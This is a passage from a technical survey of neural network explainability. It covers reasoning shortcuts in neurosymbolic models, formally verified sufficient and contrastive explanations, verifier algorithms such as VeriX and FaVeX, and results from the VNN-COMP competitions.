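Only the prototypes worked well with all three systems. The partial labelling result is surprising. If the network reads each image separately, labels for 4 and 9 should leave only the correct mapping, because reading 4 correctly determines the other even digits and reading 9 correctly determines the other odd ones. Counting shows which solutions fit the data perfectly, but training may not reach the correct one. A network that takes in both images at once can also learn more wrong mappings.

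On Kand-Logic, where the system must find patterns of shape and colour across three images, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 25% to 94%. Most of that gain came from the labelled examples, since pretraining on the same examples and their altered copies reached 91%. The method also depends on a labelled example of every concept. The score fell to 65% with one concept unlabelled and to 42% with two.

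Real driving images were much harder. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 images from the BDD-OIA dataset for the presence or absence of 21 concepts. DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose only from 8% to 16%, and the score varied between runs by about as much as its own value. Collapse fell from 82% to 35%, so the network was using more of its concepts. Some concepts were very rare, and the method assumes that images of the same concept lie close together, which is less likely for street scenes than for handwritten digits.

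The BDD-OIA labels themselves don't always mean what their names suggest. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show two frames with people crossing the road, but only one is labelled "pedestrian". In the other, the car stopped for a red light. The label therefore means something closer to "a pedestrian made the car stop", so even a perfect score on it wouldn't show that a network can detect pedestrians.

Later work makes the prototype method easier to apply. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's version, the developer has to write a training penalty for each task. Galván-López and colleagues instead train the network towards the rule-satisfying concept combinations that best match the prototypes, though the developer still has to generate the valid combinations in advance. With one labelled example per concept, concept accuracy was 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and 99% on a small Sudoku task, compared with 27% and 32%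 for an earlier method that searched the valid combinations without prototypes. Each pass through the training data took up to 50% less time than with Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method.

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tie each network output to a single logical statement, whereas earlier methods passed a probability distribution to the rules. The paper reports significantly fewer shortcuts on variants of the digit tasks.

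### Are hybrids interpretable by design?

Marra and colleagues argue that hybrids are typically "interpretable by design" if the neural and symbolic parts give the symbols the same meaning and the reasoning stays within a limited complexity. The first condition failed on MNIST-EvenOdd, where all three hybrids had concept F1 scores of 5% or less without a remedy. DeepProbLog's trace would still show correct arithmetic, but usually with the wrong digits. The design guarantees that the trace matches the symbolic computation, but the meaning of the symbols depends on the data, the rules and the training. Concept bottleneck models get closer to shared meaning because they train on concept labels. But many of them also learn to predict answers from concepts, and Marconato and colleagues warn that even accurate concepts don't guarantee that this second step is correct.

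Limited complexity is also a real restriction. When a system adds two digits, at most ten pairs can produce a given sum, and a person can read them all. With four digits, 670 combinations add up to 18. A complete trace would accurately list each combination with its probability, but a user would not read it.

A shortcut doesn't make a hybrid's answers less accurate on the kind of data it trained on, and named concepts make errors easier to find. If the system displays "red light" while a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, a passenger can tell that something is wrong. With an ordinary network that outputs only "stop", the passenger has no stated reason to compare with the road. This is a good reason to prefer a hybrid, but someone still has to check its concepts against reality before anyone relies on its explanations.

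## Computing an explanation that carries a proof

A bank can explain a decision using the entries on the application form, without learned concepts. In the toy loan network, two checks were enough to prove that the missed payment guarantees refusal, but a realistic network needs a verifier.

### Origins of the idea

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, studied models that calculate the probability of a class and answer "yes" if it reaches a threshold. Such a model is a function from features to "yes" or "no", regardless of how it calculates the probability. They converted that function into a decision diagram, a compact flow chart that gives the same answers, and computed the explanations from the diagram.

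One of their examples is a model for university admissions with four yes-or-no features. An applicant who has work experience, good grades, a pass in the entrance exam and no earlier application gets in. Three sets of features each guarantee this:

- work experience and good grades
- work experience, a first application and the exam
- a first application, the exam and good grades

No feature can be dropped from any of them, although the first set is shorter than the others.

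A decision diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) avoided using one by writing the model as constraints and querying a general-purpose solver about it. This works for any model that can be expressed as constraints, and they tried it on neural networks.

Both teams explained the same voting record, a US House Republican's votes on 16 issues. The shortest explanations of Shih and colleagues' model contained nine votes. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same data and obtained explanations of three to five votes, which they suggest may be because the networks generalise better. But each explanation describes a particular model, and the explanations differed across all four networks for the same set of votes. The shorter explanations therefore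 don't show that Ignatiev and colleagues' method is better.

### Definitions

Let v be the input whose prediction needs explaining, f(v) the predicted class, and x any other input the network could receive. The definitions below follow Marques-Silva and cover the whole input space, so a feature that isn't held fixed may take any permitted value.

| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| Sufficient explanation S | For every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v) |
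| Minimal sufficient explanation S | S is sufficient, and for every i in S, the set S without i is not |
| Minimum explanation S | S is sufficient, and no sufficient set has fewer features |
| Contrastive explanation C | Some x has xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside C and f(x) ≠ f(v), and this is true of no smaller set inside C |

Holding extra features fixed never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so testing whether a set is minimal only requires trying to drop its features one at a time.

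A sufficient explanation lists features that guaranteed the decision, and a contrastive explanation lists features that would have to change to reverse it. Suppose an applicant has a missed payment and no permanent job, and either feature alone guarantees refusal. There are then two minimal sufficient explanations, with one feature each. The only contrastive explanation contains both features, because the network would still refuse if only one of them changed.

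For the refused applicant who does have a job, the missed payment is the only minimal sufficient explanation and the only contrastive one. The job appears in neither, although the exact SHAP values for this applicant gave the opposite impression.

### The deletion algorithm

Ignatiev and colleagues compute a minimal sufficient explanation by starting with every feature fixed and trying to free them in turn:

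1. Free one feature, along with any that are already free.
2. Ask the verifier whether any input in the resulting region gets a different prediction.
3. If the verifier proves that none does, leave the feature free. If it finds a counterexample, fix the feature again.
4. Go on to the next feature until each has had one turn. The features that are still fixed form the explanation.

One pass over the features is enough. A feature stays fixed because freeing it allowed a counterexample, and that counterexample remains possible when more features are freed later.

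Take a network with three inputs between 0 and 1 and the score

g = 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + x₃ − 0.5

The network assigns the class when g is above 0. At the input (1, 1, 1), g is 2.5. The table follows the algorithm through two different orders:

| Order | Feature tested | Features free during the test | Lowest possible g | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | x₁ | x₁ | 0.5 | stays free |
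| | x₂ | x₁, x₂ | 0.5 | stays free |
| | x₃ | x₁, x₂, x₃ | −0.5 | fixed |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | x₃ | x₃ | 1.5 | stays free |
| | x₁ | x₁, x₃ | −0.5 | fixed |
| | x₂ | x₂, x₃ | −0.5 | fixed |

The first order gives {x₃} and the second gives {x₁, x₂}. Both explanations are minimal, but only {x₃} is minimum.

The verifier needs a way to establish the lowest g without trying every input. Ignatiev and colleagues describe each ReLU unit with a few constraints. For the unit in this network they are

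x₁ + x₂ − 1 = y − s, with y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, and at least one of y and s equal to 0

Here y is the unit's output, and s absorbs any negative sum. To test whether {x₃} is sufficient, the solver sets x₃ to 1, lets x₁ and x₂ vary between 0 and 1, and looks for a case where the class changes, meaning 2y + 1 − 0.5 ≤ 0. That would require y ≤ −0.25, which contradicts y ≥ 0, so no counterexample exists. This proves that {x₃} is sufficient.

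Constraints of this kind, which mix ordinary numbers with yes-or-no choices, form a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Each ReLU unit adds a choice of which variable, y or s, is zero, so the computation needed can grow exponentially with the number of units.

Ignatiev and colleagues' MILP solver took less than a second on average to find a minimal explanation on 12 small datasets with 9 to 32 features. The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. The minimal explanations kept about 60% of the features on average, and some kept all of them. Minimum explanations took much longer to find and were only slightly shorter. On the voting data, for example, they averaged 3.5 votes instead of 4.6. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) still uses the deletion algorithm with a MILP solver.

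### How the order changes the explanation

Ignatiev and colleagues also tested images of handwritten digits, using networks with 15 or 20 hidden units that only distinguished two digits, such as 1 and 3. A minimal explanation took 53 seconds on average to compute and kept 64% of the 784 pixels.

Ignatiev and colleagues' program first tested the pixels row by row from the top left corner, and the explanations ended up in the lower part of the image. Early in the run, most of the image was still fixed, so nearly any pixel could vary without changing the prediction. The pixels tested last had to stay fixed to prevent a different prediction. They comment that these explanations are logically correct but give no reasonable hint about why the network chose that digit. Two other orders, one starting with the pixels farthest from the centre and one with the dark pixels, gave different explanations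 of the same predictions.

All of these explanations are equally valid by the definition, so where the highlighted pixels fall depends partly on a choice by whoever ran the program. A reader who sees only one explanation can't tell how much. If a bank's program tested income last, income would be more likely to appear in its explanations, even where other features alone could have settled the decision.

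### Contrastive explanations and hitting sets

In the three-input network, changing any one feature leaves g above 0. Changing x₁ and x₂ together also leaves g above 0, because x₃ keeps it at 0.5 or more. But if x₃ and either x₁ or x₂ drop to 0, g falls to −0.5. The contrastive explanations are therefore {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}.

Every sufficient explanation must share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. If they shared none, all the features in the contrastive explanation would be free to vary, and the prediction could change. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each set in the collection, and it is minimal if removing any element means it is no longer a hitting set.

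| Explanations at (1, 1, 1) | Sets | Minimal hitting sets of this collection |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient | {x₃}, {x₁, x₂} | {x₁, x₃}, {x₂, x₃} |
| Contrastive | {x₁, x₃}, {x₂, x₃} | {x₃}, {x₁, x₂} |

The collection of all minimal sufficient explanations can be calculated from the collection of all contrastive ones, and vice versa. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) establishes this duality for classifiers in general, and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces it to earlier work by Raymond Reiter. So a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one. For example, if an applicant's age appears in no contrastive explanation, it appears in no minimal sufficient one either.

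Ignatiev and colleagues use hitting sets to find minimum explanations. Their second algorithm guesses the smallest set consistent with the counterexamples so far, and each failed guess produces another counterexample. One possible run on the three-input network goes like this:

| Guess: features held at 1 | Verifier's answer | What any explanation must therefore contain |
|---|---|---|
| none | counterexample (0, 0, 0) | x₁, x₂ or x₃ |
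| x₁ | counterexample (1, 0, 0) | x₂ or x₃ |
| x₂ | counterexample (0, 1, 0) | x₁ or x₃ |
| x₃ | proved sufficient | |

After three counterexamples, {x₃} is the only set of one feature that meets all the conditions. Every smaller set has already failed, so it must be minimum. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that collecting contrastive examples this way is often more efficient than searching for a minimum explanation directly. The method can still take exponentially many guesses, and Ignatiev and colleagues found no minimum explanation for any digit image within an hour.

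### Limiting how far the free features can move

When free features can take any value, an explanation must also hold for inputs that would never occur. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, point out that the usual definition of an abductive explanation treats features as independent, so it counts cases such as a pregnant man. An explanation may then include a feature only to exclude such cases.

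Cooper and Amgoud show that removing impossible inputs can create a different problem by allowing explanations that mention only features the model ignores. Their example amounts to a form with ten boxes and an eleventh field that records whether at least five boxes are ticked. Suppose a model looks only at the eleventh field, and someone has ticked every box. Among the possible inputs, any five ticked boxes guarantee the decision, so there are 252 minimal explanations that mention only boxes, besides the one that names the eleventh field. Cooper and Amgoud propose discarding an explanation if another one covers all the same possible inputs and more, which here leaves only the explanation that names the eleventh field.

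For images, nobody can write down which combinations of pixels are realistic. Researchers usually limit the free features to a perturbation radius ε around their original values instead. The definition of a sufficient explanation becomes:

For every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, and |xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε for all i outside S, then f(x) = f(v)

The definitions of minimal and minimum stay the same, except that they use this new sense of "sufficient". In a contrastive explanation, the features that change may move by at most ε. For a network that predicts a number, the condition f(x) = f(v) becomes |f(x) − f(v)| ≤ δ, where δ is the largest acceptable change in the output.

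The radius can change the explanation completely. These are the results for the three-input network at (1, 1, 1):

| Radius | Minimal sufficient explanations |
|---|---|
| ε below 0.5 | the empty set |
| ε from 0.5 to just below 0.83 | {x₁}, {x₂} and {x₃} |
| ε from about 0.83 to 1 | {x₃} and {x₁, x₂} |

With a small radius, no permitted change alters the prediction, so the explanation is empty. With ε = 0.6, holding x₁ at 1 is enough to guarantee the prediction, because g can't fall below 0.7. But the input (1, 0, 0), which lies outside this radius, also has x₁ = 1, and its score is −0.5.

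The restriction means the explanation can no longer be used as a rule for other cases, because the guarantee covers only inputs within a radius of the original one. If "x₃ = 1 guarantees this class" held over the whole input space, a bank could apply it to its next applicant. Marques-Silva describes the restriction as trading global validity for a local definition that existing tools can handle. Those tools search for adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that alter the prediction, and they can run the same search with some features held fixed.

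A radius also makes little sense for yes-or-no features. If a bank set ε to 0.1 for the missed-payment column, the verifier would check values such as 0.93, which no applicant has, but would not check the change from 1 to 0.

### VeriX

*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied the method to networks that recognise ten digits or ten kinds of traffic sign. VeriX runs the deletion algorithm within a radius and uses a verifier called Marabou for the checks.

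VeriX orders the pixels by sensitivity. It alters one pixel at a time, by setting it to zero in a traffic sign image or inverting its brightness in a digit image, and measures the effect on the network's confidence in the predicted class. It then tries to free the least sensitive pixels first, because they are the most likely to be freed successfully, which should keep the explanation small.

| | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
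|---|---|---|
| Pixels per image | 784 | 1,024 |
| Hidden layers | two layers of 10 units | two convolutional layers and one layer of 20 units |
| Network accuracy | 92.3% | 93.8% |
| Radius, as a share of the brightness range | 5% | 0.5% |
| Pixels in explanation, sensitivity order | 181 | 357 |
| Pixels in explanation, random order | 294 | 384 |
| Seconds per explanation, sensitivity order | 175 | 854 |
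| Seconds per explanation, random order | 157 | 814 |

Ordering the pixels by sensitivity made the digit explanations 39% smaller but took about 11% more time. It made much less difference on the traffic signs. Each sensitivity score describes a single pixel, so the scores don't show which pixels matter in combination, and the resulting explanation isn't guaranteed to be the smallest possible.

Computation time rises quickly with network size. With a radius of 3%, computing an explanation for a small convolutional network took 83 minutes per digit and 3.6 hours per traffic sign.

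The digit explanations include many background pixels. To recognise a "2", the network needs the pixels of the stroke to be white and certain other pixels to stay dark, since white there could turn the image into a "0" or a "3". While computing an explanation, VeriX collects a counterexample for each pixel it includes. Wu and colleagues could therefore mark which pixels in an image of a "1" ruled out an "8", a "5" and a "2".

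VeriX was also tested on a network that helps an aircraft stay on a taxiway. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline using a picture from a camera on the right wing, reduced to 27 × 54 greyscale pixels. It has hidden layers of 20 and 10 units. With a radius of 5%, the explanations included the centreline, the more distant line at the edge, and an empty area at the bottom middle of the image, where the absence of a line helps the network estimate the aircraft's position.

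Wu and colleagues suggest that modest changes, such as different brightness in different weather, will leave the estimate within an acceptable range. The proof doesn't support this, because a change in the weather would also alter the pixels that the explanation holds fixed. The proof also limits only how far the estimate can move from the network's original estimate, not how far it can be from the aircraft's true position, and the network was wrong by 0.82 metres on average.

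### Testing explanations from Anchors and SIS

A verifier can also check a set of features that came from somewhere else. When Bassan and colleagues tested Anchors in this way, they also tested SIS, another tool that uses sampling to look for a small set of features that nearly settles the prediction. These are the full results:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
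| Anchors: sets proved sufficient | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| SIS: sets proved sufficient | 22% | 0% | 6% |
| Anchors: seconds per image | 0.56 | 1.17 | 0.14 |
| SIS: seconds per image | 323 | 554 | 95 |
| Deletion algorithm: seconds per image | 208 | 1,838 | 23,504 |

Anchors is hundreds of times faster than the deletion algorithm, even on the easiest dataset. On MNIST, however, SIS took longer than computing an explanation with a proof.

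The percentages may be somewhat too low because Bassan and colleagues' verifier, CORA, can fail to prove that a set is sufficient when it is. CORA calculates a range that is certain to contain the network's outputs but may be wider than necessary.

The radii are also very small. Ordinary image files store brightness in 255 steps, so on the usual scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of a step. On that scale, no other ordinary image file lies within the radius used for CIFAR-10. The 3% then describes the network only as a mathematical function, and a verified explanation with the same radius guarantees nothing about any other picture saved in that format.

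Supporters of Anchors can answer that it aims for explanations that hold on 95% of random samples, not for a proof. Tests by Wu and colleagues strengthen this defence, because many anchors were much more reliable than that target requires. The tests pasted other images over the parts of each picture that Anchors had left out of its explanation, which is close to how Anchors tests image explanations. After 100 such changes, 52% of the digit explanations and 23% of the traffic-sign explanations had never failed. If each had been right exactly 95% of the time, only about 0.6% would have passed all 100 tests (0.95¹⁰⁰, assuming independent changes).

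In the same test, VeriX's digit explanations contained 181 pixels on average, against 495 for Anchors. This doesn't show that VeriX is better overall, because its explanations only had to withstand changes of up to 5% in the remaining pixels, whereas the test of Anchors replaced them with other pictures.

### When the proof itself is wrong

Wu and colleagues prove that the deletion algorithm returns a sufficient explanation if the verifier is sound, meaning it never reports a proof when a counterexample exists. For the explanation to be minimal, the verifier must also be complete, meaning it finds a proof whenever one exists. Incompleteness is less serious than unsoundness because it only leaves extra features in the explanation. When Wu and colleagues switched to a faster, incomplete method, the average explanation for a digit grew from 181 to 331 pixels, but every explanation was still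 sufficient.

Rounding can undermine soundness because the mathematics usually assumes exact numbers, while a computer rounds them at every step. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0 instead of 1. Few networks combine numbers of such different sizes, but smaller errors can build up over many layers, and they matter when a score is close to the threshold. In the three-input network with ε = 0.5 and all features free, the lowest possible g is exactly 0. This is a counterexample because the class requires g to be above 0, but even a tiny rounding error could make the computed minimum positive and cause the counterexample to be missed.

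Solvers also round, and a MILP solver normally accepts a constraint that holds to within a small tolerance. One precaution is to require a proof that g stays above a margin larger than any plausible rounding error, not just above 0.

Verifiers are also complicated programs, and a bug could make one report a proof that doesn't exist. In the deletion algorithm, the last successful query covers all the features that end up free, so a second, independent verifier can confirm that the explanation is sufficient by repeating only that query. The fixed features are easier to check, because each has its own counterexample, and anyone with access to the network can run it on that counterexample. Checking a typical VeriX digit explanation this way takes one repeated proof and 181 runs of the network.

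These runs should use the network that makes the real decisions. A verifier often works on a copy converted to another file format, and if the conversion introduced an error, a valid proof about the copy may not hold for the original.

A more thorough solution is for the explainer to output a certificate that a much simpler program can check, as Lean checks a mathematical proof. Marques-Silva calls such certification a hallmark of automated reasoning, but in 2024 could cite certified explainers only for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class. Ordinary training doesn't make a neural network monotonic.

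## What happens when the verifier runs out of time

The deletion algorithm needs the verifier to answer every query, but on larger networks an answer may take too long to wait for, so users set a time limit. If a query reaches the limit, the algorithm has neither a proof nor a counterexample, so it keeps the feature it was testing in the explanation to be safe. An explanation can therefore be long because the network is hard to analyse, even if the decision depends on only a few features.

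### Why a single query can be hard

Bassan and colleagues note that deciding whether a region contains a counterexample is NP-complete. As with checking an extracted rule, every known method that always reaches an answer takes exponential time in the worst case.

Verifying a neural network can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 or 1, and a puzzle requires that a is 1, b is 1 or c is 0. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 for the only combination that breaks this condition (a = 0, b = 0, c = 1) and 0 for the other seven. A network can have one such unit for each condition and add up their outputs. The total is 0 only if the input solves the whole puzzle, so a fast way to check whether the total can be 0 would also be a fast way to solve any such puzzle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues,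 2025) describes 100 test problems based on this idea, with up to 100 variables and 500 conditions. Extra units in those networks rule out inputs between 0 and 1.

Verifying a trained network can take a long time because of ReLU units whose input can be either positive or negative within the region. If a unit's input is always positive or always negative, the verifier can treat the unit as a linear function. Otherwise it has two cases to consider, so 20 such units give up to about a million combinations, and 60 give up to about 10¹⁸. Each feature that the deletion algorithm frees enlarges the region, which can increase the number of these units.

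The number of uncertain units also depends on how the network is built. ReluSplitter, a tool for making harder tests for verifiers, rewrites a network so that more units are uncertain but the outputs stay the same. If a bank's network were rewritten this way, the copy would make the same decisions, but a verifier might time out on it and produce a longer explanation than for the original.

### Fast bounds and why they are loose

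Before considering any combinations, a verifier calculates bounds, ranges certain to contain the network's scores. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each unit, layer by layer.

Bassan and colleagues give an example with three inputs, where the second and third are held at 1 and the first can vary from 0 to 1. One hidden unit adds twice the first input, twice the second and the third, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Repeating this calculation through the rest of the network gives a score between 15 and 22 for class 1, and between 46 and 55 for class 2. Class 2 always scores higher, so the second and third inputs are a sufficient explanation.

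That proof works because the two ranges are far apart. Now take a network that assigns a class when this score is above 0:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5, with x between 0 and 1

The two units are identical and cancel out, so the score is always 0.5. But interval bounds treat each unit separately, as a value anywhere from 0 to 1, so the lowest score appears to be 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. No input produces that score, but the verifier can't rule it out and so proves nothing. Units in a real network also share inputs, and the resulting errors can build up from layer to layer.

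Methods such as CROWN reduce this problem by tracking how each unit depends on x. They bound each unit's output with one straight line above it and one below. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) equals x, so the score is x − x + 0.5, or exactly 0.5.

If x can range from −1 to 1, the units are uncertain and the lines no longer fit exactly. The line 0.5x + 0.5 is never below ReLU(x), and the line αx is never above it for any α from 0 to 1. With the lower line for the first unit and the upper line for the second, the score is at least

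αx − (0.5x + 0.5) + 0.5 = (α − 0.5)x

With α = 0, this can be as low as −0.5, no better than the interval bound. With α = 0.5, it is always 0, which is the best possible value but still not above 0. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good values of α automatically, but here even the best α isn't enough to prove a fact that is obvious from the formula.

### Branch-and-bound

Splitting the problem into two cases completes the proof. If x is at least 0, the score is x − x + 0.5 = 0.5. If x is negative, both units output 0, so the score is again 0.5.

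Branch-and-bound applies this idea repeatedly:

1. Search the region for a counterexample, and stop if one turns up.
2. Calculate a lower bound on the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of its strongest rival. If the bound is above 0, this case is proved.
3. Otherwise, choose an uncertain unit and split the case into two, one with the unit on and one with it off. Go through the same steps for each.
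4. Report a proof once every case is proved, or "inconclusive" if time runs out first.

Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best verifiers have converged on this method, using graphics processors to calculate linear bounds like those above. Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. In the worst case, each split doubles the number of cases, so a machine twice as fast can handle only one more uncertain unit in the same time.

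### From one query to a whole explanation

Finding a minimal explanation takes about one query per feature, or 784 for a handwritten digit. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, the whole run could take 13 hours.

Finding a minimum explanation is harder still. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, credit Pablo Barceló and colleagues with proving in 2020 that the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-hard for neural networks. The class Σ₂ᴾ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works whatever happens next?" Here the choice is a small set of features to hold fixed, and it works if the prediction stays the same however the other features vary. Even if a verifier answered every query instantly, finding the smallest set would still require searching through the possible sets, and a digit image has about 2 × 10²² sets of ten pixels.

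Part of this difficulty is not specific to neural networks. Even for a decision tree, finding a minimum explanation (the smallest possible) is NP-hard, although finding a minimal one (from which nothing can be removed) takes only polynomial time. Finding the smallest contrastive explanation for a neural network is also NP-hard.

### How a timeout lengthens an explanation

In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) illustrate the effect of timeouts with a small network that has nine input features and was trained on breast cancer data. They run the deletion algorithm twice with a radius of 0.6. The first run follows the standard rule and fixes any feature whose query times out. The second leaves such a feature free in later queries and labels it "unknown".

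| Feature tested | Standard rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ to x₅, in turn | proof each time: all stay free | proof each time: all stay free |
| x₆ | counterexample: fixed | counterexample: fixed |
| x₇ | timeout: fixed | timeout: unknown, stays free |
| x₈ | proof: stays free | counterexample: fixed |
| x₉ | timeout: fixed | counterexample: fixed |
| Explanation | x₆, x₇, x₉ | x₆, x₈, x₉ and the unknown x₇ |

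(This is only an illustration. The network has four hidden units, which allow at most 16 combinations, so a good verifier could settle every query.)

Under the standard rule, the explanation contains three features, but only x₆ was kept because of a counterexample. The other two might be unnecessary, and a reader who sees only the final list can't tell which two they are.

The new rule sorts the features into three groups. The verifier has proved that the invariant features can vary together without changing the prediction. A feature is counterfactual if releasing it led to a counterexample, and unknown if its query was inconclusive. De Palma and colleagues call the counterfactual and unknown features together a "verifier-optimal robust explanation". This explanation is still sufficient, because every feature outside it is invariant. If the verifier never times out, no features are unknown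 and the result is an ordinary minimal explanation.

Leaving unknown features free also saves time. Later queries then cover a larger region, which makes counterexamples easier to find, and a query ends as soon as the verifier finds one.

But the counterfactual label is weaker than it appears. In the first run, the verifier proved that x₈ can vary along with x₁ to x₅ if the other features are held fixed, so x₆, x₇ and x₉ are sufficient. Yet the second run places x₈ among the features that De Palma and colleagues describe as more important. Their example therefore isn't verifier-optimal by their own formal definition, under which the verifier must be unable to prove that any further feature can vary along with the invariant ones.

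A counterexample may not involve the feature the algorithm just freed. The verifier never determined whether x₇ could change the prediction in combination with x₁ to x₅. If x₇ could, the counterexamples for x₈ and x₉ might be due to x₇ alone. A user could retest each counterfactual feature with the unknown ones held fixed, but this would bring back some of the timeouts.

### FaVeX on small networks

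De Palma and colleagues also developed FaVeX, an algorithm that can compute either type of explanation. It first tries to free large batches of features at once, and halves a batch when a query fails. When it reaches a single feature it can't free, it tests the remaining features one at a time. It can also reuse the splits from one query as the starting point for the next. To find counterexamples, it starts from the input where the previous search came closest to altering the prediction, and changes only the newly freed feature.

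They tested it on four networks:

| Network | Layers | ReLU units | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC-10x2 | 3 | 20 | 31,000 |
| FC-50x2 | 3 | 100 | 157,000 |
| CNN-3 | 3 | about 24,600 | 218,000 |
| CNN-7 | 7 | about 230,000 | 17.2 million |

On the two small networks, they computed standard explanations for 100 images from each dataset. For comparison, they ran the same verifier with two older strategies, one that tests every feature separately, as VeriX does, and one that always works in batches.

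| Network and images | Radius | Pixels in explanation | Seconds, one at a time | Seconds, batches | Seconds, FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-10x2, digits | 0.1 | 71 | 183 | 65 | 21 |
| FC-10x2, traffic signs | 0.05 | 352 | 518 | 345 | 26 |
| FC-50x2, digits | 0.2 | 83 | 243 | 146 | 48 |
| FC-50x2, traffic signs | 0.1 | 287 | 688 | 477 | 30 |
| FC-50x2, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 204 | 468 | 198 | 14 |

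FaVeX was 3 to 16 times as fast as the batch strategy, and its explanations were just as long. Much of the gain came from the narrower search for counterexamples. On CIFAR-10, reusing splits cut the batch strategy's time from 198 to 111 seconds, the narrower search cut it to 25, and switching to one feature at a time cut it to 14.

### Results on the larger networks

The two larger networks were harder, even though their training was designed to make them robust to small changes in the input. De Palma and colleagues limited each query to 60 seconds and used FaVeX for both types of explanation. The table gives averages:

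| Network and images | Radius | Type of explanation | Pixels | Counterfactual | Unknown | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, digits | 0.25 | standard | 248 | 0 | 248 | 45 minutes |
| | | verifier-optimal | 255 | 160 | 94 | 10 minutes |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | standard | 461 | 0 | 461 | 2.5 hours |
| | | verifier-optimal | 462 | 210 | 252 | 19 minutes |
| CNN-7, digits | 0.25 | standard | 452 | 0 | 452 | 4.0 hours |
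| | | verifier-optimal | 457 | 207 | 249 | 1.2 hours |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | standard | 731 | 0 | 731 | 7.1 hours |
| | | verifier-optimal | 733 | 467 | 266 | 1.8 hours |

The standard method found no counterexamples on either network. On CNN-7, the average digit explanation contained 452 of the 784 pixels, and there was no evidence that any of them were necessary. The true minimal explanations might be almost as long or much shorter. Holding these pixels fixed guarantees the prediction within the radius, but the explanation doesn't show which parts of the image mattered.

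The CNN-7 figures are averages over only the first three test images from each dataset, so one unusual image could shift them considerably. The CNN-3 figures cover ten images each. The times also suggest that the verifier often stopped before reaching its time limit, since 452 full timeouts would have taken about seven and a half hours.

Verifier-optimal explanations took about an eighth to a third of the time and were less than 3% longer. They are still long, but they give the reader a smaller group of pixels to look at first. De Palma and colleagues show one digit in which the counterfactual pixels cover a small area and suggest how the digit could turn into another. The smaller group is less helpful on CIFAR-10, where it still contains 467 of 1,024 pixels with CNN-7.

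The settings also affect which pixels count as counterfactual. When De Palma and colleagues changed only the number of saved splits that FaVeX could reuse, the average number of counterfactual pixels for digits on CNN-7 fell from 207 to 186. When they tested the pixels in VeriX's order instead, it fell to 123, and the whole explanation grew to 547 pixels.

FaVeX's shortcuts helped less on the largest network. Compared with testing pixels one at a time, they cut the time for a verifier-optimal explanation by 44% on digits but only 5% on CIFAR-10. Reusing splits made almost no difference, probably because the network has so many units that a split useful for one query is unlikely to help with the next. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation still takes around an hour or more on networks of this size, which are small compared with those used in many real applications.

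### What verifiers can handle now

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers every year. Each problem is a single query, and the verifier must find a proof or a counterexample within a time limit. In 2025, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main track, 1,493 of them by finding a proof. Three of the seven tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a counterexample without providing it.

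*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 tools competed on 3,618 problems and that α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck came second. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

The test networks vary enormously in size:

| Test | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Average time limit per query |
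|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 minutes |
| Image classification (VGG16) | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 20 minutes |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | about 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds |

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest lattice network has 67 million parameters but only two inputs. VGG16 has eight times as many parameters as CNN-7, but some queries about it allow only one pixel to change. Verifiers also can't necessarily solve every query about a network in the competition, because the organisers want problems that separate the best tools from the rest.

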